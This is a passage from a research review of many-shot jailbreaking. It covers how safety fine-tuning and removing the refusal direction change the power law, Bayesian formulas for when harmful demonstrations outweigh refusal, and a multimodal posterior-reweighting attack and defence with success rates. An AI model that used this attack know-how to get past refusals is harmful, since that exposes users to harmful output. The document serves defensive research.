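#### The slope of the power law

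Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the intercept of the many-shot power law but left its slope about the same, whereas in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments the slope changed. The table shows how much the logarithm of the harmful answer's negative log-likelihood changed each time the number of demonstrations doubled. Negative values mean adding demonstrations made the harmful answer more likely.

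| Test set | Original model, tags removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Removing the tags significantly flattened the slope on all three sets of harmful requests, and fine-tuning flattened it further. For insults, the original model's slope was −0.013 with or without the tags, so only fine-tuning helped. On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's slope became slightly positive, so more demonstrations made the harmful answer less likely.

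Fine-tuning also improved the model's written answers. With the longest prompts, two AI judges rated 54–79% of the original model's answers to harmful requests as appropriate, compared with 96–99% of the fine-tuned model's. For insults, the share rose from 3–4% to 97–100%. Tag removal alone brought the share to 99–100% on harmful requests but only to 27–46% on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that tag removal worked so well partly because a small model struggles to interpret unfamiliar labels.

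The slope was still negative on harmful requests from the same source as the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate from it to estimate that jailbreaks would start to reappear at about 256 demonstrations. They could not test this because the prompt would be roughly four times as long as the model's context window. Fine-tuning may only have delayed the failure on these requests.

They attribute the change in slope to the invented labels, and report that without those examples the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This explanation is plausible, but Anil and colleagues also used different models and data.

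#### What the training may have changed

Fine-tuning also removed the effect of the insult demonstrations, which suppression of r can't explain, so it did more than protect r. The model may have learned a general rule against imitating a badly behaved assistant. But because the training data included both behaviours, it may instead have learned two separate corrections, one of which protected r.

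A variant of the training more strongly suggests a change in character. Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the harmful answers in the demonstrations, while still giving a proper answer of its own at the end. They hoped to sharpen the distinction between the "fake" assistant and the real one. The slopes flattened markedly, but they did not pursue the variant further because the model might also have been learning to behave badly. The result fits the idea that a model resists demonstrations when it treats the demonstrated assistant as someone else, but it is weak evidence for the persona explanation because they did not measure a persona direction.

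### Ordinary learning and over-refusal after training

To see whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from examples, Ackerman and Panickssery gave it sequences of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by the matching sequence of the words "odds" and "evens". The prompts contained 1 to 64 examples and no instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

Training can therefore reduce vulnerability to harmful demonstrations while preserving this kind of in-context learning, but that doesn't show that r is the part that can be separated from such learning. The training could have protected the refusal signal, taught the model not to apply a demonstrated task to harmful requests, or stopped it from adopting the demonstrated character. The evidence is also limited because the training data included number-sequence puzzles specifically to preserve this ability. A fairer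 test would use a different kind of learning, such as picking up a harmless tone or role from examples. A model trained to ignore a demonstrated character might do this less well.

Fine-tuning significantly reduced refusals on 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that models often mistake for harmful ones. The model still refused harmful prompts at least as often as before. These were single requests, however, so the results don't show whether the model would refuse a harmless question after a series of harmful demonstrations. The insult tests come closer to testing this because their final questions were harmless, and the model answered nearly all of them appropriately.

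In long harmless conversations, judges comparing pairs of answers preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied training set would fix this. When the judges rated each answer separately, the differences in appropriateness were not statistically significant.

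### The comparison that is missing

A direct test would start from one chat model and train several versions on the same refusal data. One version would receive ordinary refusal training, and the others would train with one or several directions removed. Each version would then receive the same harmful requests after 0 to 256 harmful demonstrations, with harmless demonstrations of equal length as a control. If all the versions became equally resistant, learning to refuse without r would have added no resistance beyond that from ordinary refusal training.

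If only the versions trained without r resisted the demonstrations, the refusal-direction explanation would become more plausible, though a stronger refusal signal could also overcome a persona or task set up by the demonstrations. If those versions failed as badly as the ordinary one but still refused plain requests with r removed, suppression of r could not fully explain their failure. The demonstrations would have to weaken the new ways of refusing too, or bypass them all.

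As a complementary test, a researcher could remove the refusal direction from the model that Ackerman and Panickssery trained and repeat the many-shot prompts. If the model kept refusing, the training had given it a way to refuse that doesn't need r. If it stopped refusing even without demonstrations, it still depended on r, and the training had probably made r harder for a prompt to suppress or outweigh.

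All the versions should share a base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared 91 jailbreak templates across models that differed only in their random seeds. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs when only the safety training seed differed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed differed. Comparing defences built on different base models could therefore confuse a chance effect of pretraining with an effect of the defence. Repeating the comparison on several base models would show whether the result holds beyond one pretraining run.

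## Mathematical models of how demonstrations accumulate

In 2025, Bigelow and colleagues published a formula, revised in March 2026, for how demonstrations and steering combine to change a model's behaviour. Adding the refusal direction, r, is a form of steering, so the formula might describe how r and harmful demonstrations counteract each other. However, they tested it mainly on personality questions and did not measure r or refusal of harmful requests.

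### Demonstrations as evidence and steering as a prior

The formula treats a language model as weighing a concept c, such as a psychopathic character, against c′, which covers everything else. By Bayes' rule,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how probable c is before any demonstrations, and the likelihood ratio describes how much better c predicts the demonstrations than c′ does. Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting probability the model's belief in c, and assume that the model gives an answer that fits c with this probability.

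If every demonstration fits c and counts equally against c′, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, N. Real models learn more slowly than this, so the formula multiplies the evidence by N^(−α), a factor based on the power law from earlier many-shot experiments. The result is γN^(1−α), where γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the effect of each added demonstration shrinks. With α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations.

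For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, and that the log-odds of a concept rise linearly with the activation's component along its direction. Adding m units of that direction then shifts the log-odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. They interpret this constant shift as a change in the prior odds. If b is the log prior odds without steering, the full formula is

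log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The paper also writes the formula as a probability, but the signs are inconsistent, apparently because it mixes two conventions for the sigmoid function. The log-odds version avoids this problem.

### The crossover point

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds reach zero. Setting the formula to zero gives γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), so the crossover point is

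N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is zero or negative. If it is positive, the behaviour is already the more likely one without demonstrations.

For example, with the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering is N* = 6² = 36. Steering against the behaviour with a·m = −2 raises the crossover to 8² = 64, and steering towards the behaviour with a·m = +2 lowers it to 4² = 16. The table shows the probability of the behaviour.

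| Demonstrations | a·m = −2 | No steering | a·m = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The log-odds rise smoothly, but the probability again appears to cross a threshold. A small amount of steering can therefore change the probability a lot near the crossover but hardly at all far from it.

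On this account, a fixed amount of steering can only delay the change, because as long as α is below 1, the evidence keeps growing and eventually outweighs any constant. For example, a·m = −10 would move the crossover only to 256 demonstrations. A lasting defence would have to reduce γ, or make the amount of steering depend on the prompt, as the restoration test does.

Safety training seems to leave models vulnerable to long prompts of harmful demonstrations. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted an earlier Bayesian formula to Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The tuned model had a lower fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour back. They conclude that the training lowered the prior but did not change how easily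 the model learns the behaviour from examples.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of nihilism. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with 0 to 128 demonstrations, and steered each model at the layer where steering worked best. For each combination of demonstration count and steering strength, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts.

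In Llama, the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and its predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. The crossover correlation was also 0.97 in Gemma but only 0.91 in Qwen. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B about as well as the 8B version, although the larger model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations.

The results are impressive for a formula with four fitted parameters, but the held-out test was fairly easy. In each round, Bigelow and colleagues withheld two or three neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the formula to the rest, including data for every number of demonstrations. This tested whether the formula can predict the effect of a new steering strength, but not whether it can predict behaviour at 128 demonstrations from data at 16. Many of the probabilities were also close to 0 or 1,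 and almost any S-shaped curve that rises in the right place would correlate well with them, so the crossover points are a harder test.

Arora and colleagues tested extrapolation in small models trained on artificial data by fitting several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law. On full curves from seven real chat models, however, it did about as well as formulas with no Bayesian basis. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, and the same caution should apply to the formula that includes steering.

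That formula also departs from the power law that its discount is based on. In the invented example without steering, the negative log-likelihood of the matching answer is 2.1 at 16 demonstrations, 0.13 at 64 and 0.00005 at 256. It falls by a factor of 17 when N first quadruples and by a factor of about 2,800 when N quadruples again, whereas a power law with no floor would fall by the same factor both times. Log-likelihoods at high N could show which curve fits better, though averaging over prompts might make the difference harder to see.

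The formula works only for moderate steering. With very large vectors, the answers moved towards 50% yes and 50% no, even after many demonstrations. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### What additivity says about the refusal direction

The central result is that the effects of demonstrations and steering add in log-odds. This would happen if both changed a single internal quantity, such as the projection onto r, or if they worked through separate mechanisms whose effects add at the output.

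Separate effects can easily add in this way, because a model computes a score for each possible next token from its final activation, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores. Suppose steering along one direction raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2, and demonstrations raise it by 3 through a perpendicular direction. The log-odds then rise by 5, as they would if both acted along the same direction.

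Measuring activations could distinguish the two possibilities. In the invented example, the behaviour has a 50% chance at 16 demonstrations with a·m = +2, at 36 with no steering, and at 64 with a·m = −2. A researcher could find three such combinations for harmful requests by steering along r. Here, a·m = −2 means adding enough of r to lower the log-odds of compliance by 2. If the demonstrations act only by lowering the projection onto r, the projection after steering should be the same in all three combinations. If the demonstrations leave that projection unchanged and act elsewhere, the projection after steering should be highest at 64 demonstrations, where the researcher added r, and lowest at 16, where they subtracted it.

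A good fit also can't show whether the demonstrations change the model's persona or its task. Bigelow and colleagues tried a task with no persona, in which the demonstrations swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The held-out correlation was still 0.96, compared with 0.87 for personality traits that the models already tended to show.

#### Vectors from prompts with demonstrations

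Bigelow and colleagues normally computed each steering vector as a difference in means from single questions, but they also computed vectors from questions that followed several demonstrations. When rescaled to the same length, the vectors computed after demonstrations steered less well than the single-question vectors, even though the demonstrations had already evoked the concept. Their direction also changed abruptly as soon as the prompt contained one demonstration.

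This could affect measurements of s(N), the projection of a harmful request onto r after N demonstrations. Researchers compute r from single requests, but the direction that separates refusal from compliance might change once demonstrations are present. Part of a fall in s(N) could then come from the refusal signal rotating rather than weakening. An easy check would be to recompute r from harmful and harmless requests placed after the same N demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for the weaker vectors, and they ran this test on only one dataset in Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unclear whether refusal behaves the same way.

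### Whether steering acts like a prior

A prior should have the same effect whatever evidence follows. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea by giving models a record of coin flips, steering their predicted chance of heads, and then showing them more flips. A steering vector that stays in place at every token of the record acts as a constant offset that new evidence doesn't remove, which agrees with the formula.

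After 16 new flips, a vector added only once, at the last few tokens of the record, kept at most 12% of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B. A real record of flips kept 42% and 43% of its effect. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the steering, so the new flips must have erased it. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, the effect of the single addition lasted about as well as that of a real record.

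Li, Wu and colleagues propose that models re-read evidence from the prompt each time they use it, rather than keeping a running count. If so, harmful demonstrations have a lasting advantage over a single edit to the activations, because the model can still re-read them while it writes its answer. Restoring the projection onto r only at the tokens of the final request might therefore lose its effect during the answer. Extending this proposal from coin flips to refusal is a large extrapolation, but the possibility is a reason to also test edits that continue through the answer.

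The same experiments show that a model's "belief" can depend on how researchers measure it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 flips strongly affected the probability the model gave to heads on the next flip, but barely changed its answer when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. Harmful demonstrations might similarly change what a model does without changing what it says about its own values. The persona explanation predicts a change in both, so researchers should measure them separately.

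A steering vector's effect may also depend on which answer is already more likely. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector that was built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B but instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, was already more probable. If r behaved like this, adding it after many harmful demonstrations could make compliance more likely. This doesn't seem to be a general rule for refusal, since Zhong and Li partly restored refusal by adding r to a Llama model that a persona vector had made compliant.

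Dividing the model into one concept and everything else is also a simplification. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also affected its belief in anger. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that steering can change the probability of concepts whose representations overlap with the target's. A formula for refusal may therefore need separate terms for harm recognition, refusal and character.

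### The posterior-reweighting account

A September 2026 study applies Bayesian reasoning to harmful requests directly. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, assume that a safety-trained model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. Training makes the harmful mode improbable but doesn't remove it, and demonstrations then shift the odds between the two. For H harmful and B benign demonstrations,

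log-odds of the harmful mode = L₀ + pH − qB

L₀ is the starting log-odds, and p and q are the average evidence from a harmful and a benign demonstration. The account predicts more harmful answers when harmful demonstrations are more numerous, make up a larger share of the prompt's demonstrations, or cover more kinds of harm. It also predicts saturation, where further demonstrations make little difference once the harmful mode is nearly certain.

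Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As the number of harmful demonstrations increased from 0 to 12, the attack success rate with text inputs rose from 21.5% to 61.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 10.8% to 46.9% in GPT-5.4. With the total fixed at eight demonstrations, the rate also rose as more of them were harmful and as they covered more harm categories. Unlike in ordinary many-shot jailbreaking, the researchers also used an adversarial method to alter the inputs, including the final request, which is why some attacks succeeded with no demonstrations.

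The results agree with Dai and Patel on the share of harmful examples, but the evidence on variety is mixed. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mixing topics, and in their tests prompt length mattered more than how harmful the examples were.

The account also can't be right for long prompts as written, because it subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar harmful demonstrations, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds and each pair subtracts 0.1, ten similar demonstrations add 5.5 but twenty add only 1. The account would predict that a long, repetitive prompt works worse than a short one, unless the penalty per pair shrinks as the prompt grows.

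#### Evidence for two modes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B while it answered under different sets of demonstrations. They fitted models with one to four clusters, and two clusters gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. This only weakly supports a harmful mode that exists before the answer, because refusals and harmful answers are very different texts, and their activations could form two clusters whatever mechanism produced them. The study also did not measure r, so the "harmful mode" could be a low projection onto r, or it could be a task or a character.

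A defence based on the account adds benign demonstrations as counter-evidence when a separate detector classifies an input as moderately risky. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the benign demonstrations alone reduced the success rate of text attacks from 53.1% to 30.1%. Adding refusals for the riskiest inputs reduced it to 24.4%. The demonstrations came immediately before the final request, so their position may explain part of the benefit.

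### How fast the evidence grows

The formulas also differ in how quickly demonstrations add up. In the basic posterior-reweighting formula, each harmful demonstration raises the log-odds by the same amount, so any levelling off comes from the sigmoid. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, each demonstration adds less than the one before. Returns diminish even faster in Dai and Patel's regression, because it uses the logarithm of the number of demonstrations.

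Zhang and colleagues' own data suggest diminishing returns. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the first four demonstrations raised the log-odds of a successful text attack by 1.03, the next four by 0.38 and the last four by 0.35. The first four also raised the log-odds most in the other six models. A ceiling on the success rate well below 100% could produce a similar pattern. The account allows for such a ceiling, but the equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted did not include one. The equation's predictions for held-out conditions were fairly accurate, with an average error of about 3 percentage points, but those conditions fell within the same small range of demonstration counts.

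The choice of mathematical model matters a lot for longer prompts. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are −6 with no demonstrations and −2 with 16. If they rise linearly with the number of demonstrations, N, compliance becomes more likely than refusal at 24 demonstrations. If they rise with the square root of N, this happens at 36, and if they rise with the logarithm of N + 1, it happens at about 69. Measurements at only 0 and 16 demonstrations cannot distinguish between these predictions.

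The shape of the curve could also help test the refusal-direction explanation. If the log-odds of refusal depend linearly on the projection onto r, and demonstrations act only through that projection, then s(N) should follow the same curve as the log-odds. In the square-root case, the projection should fall as much between 16 and 64 demonstrations as it did over the first 16. If the projection stopped falling after a few demonstrations while refusal kept weakening, something else would have to explain the rest of the change.
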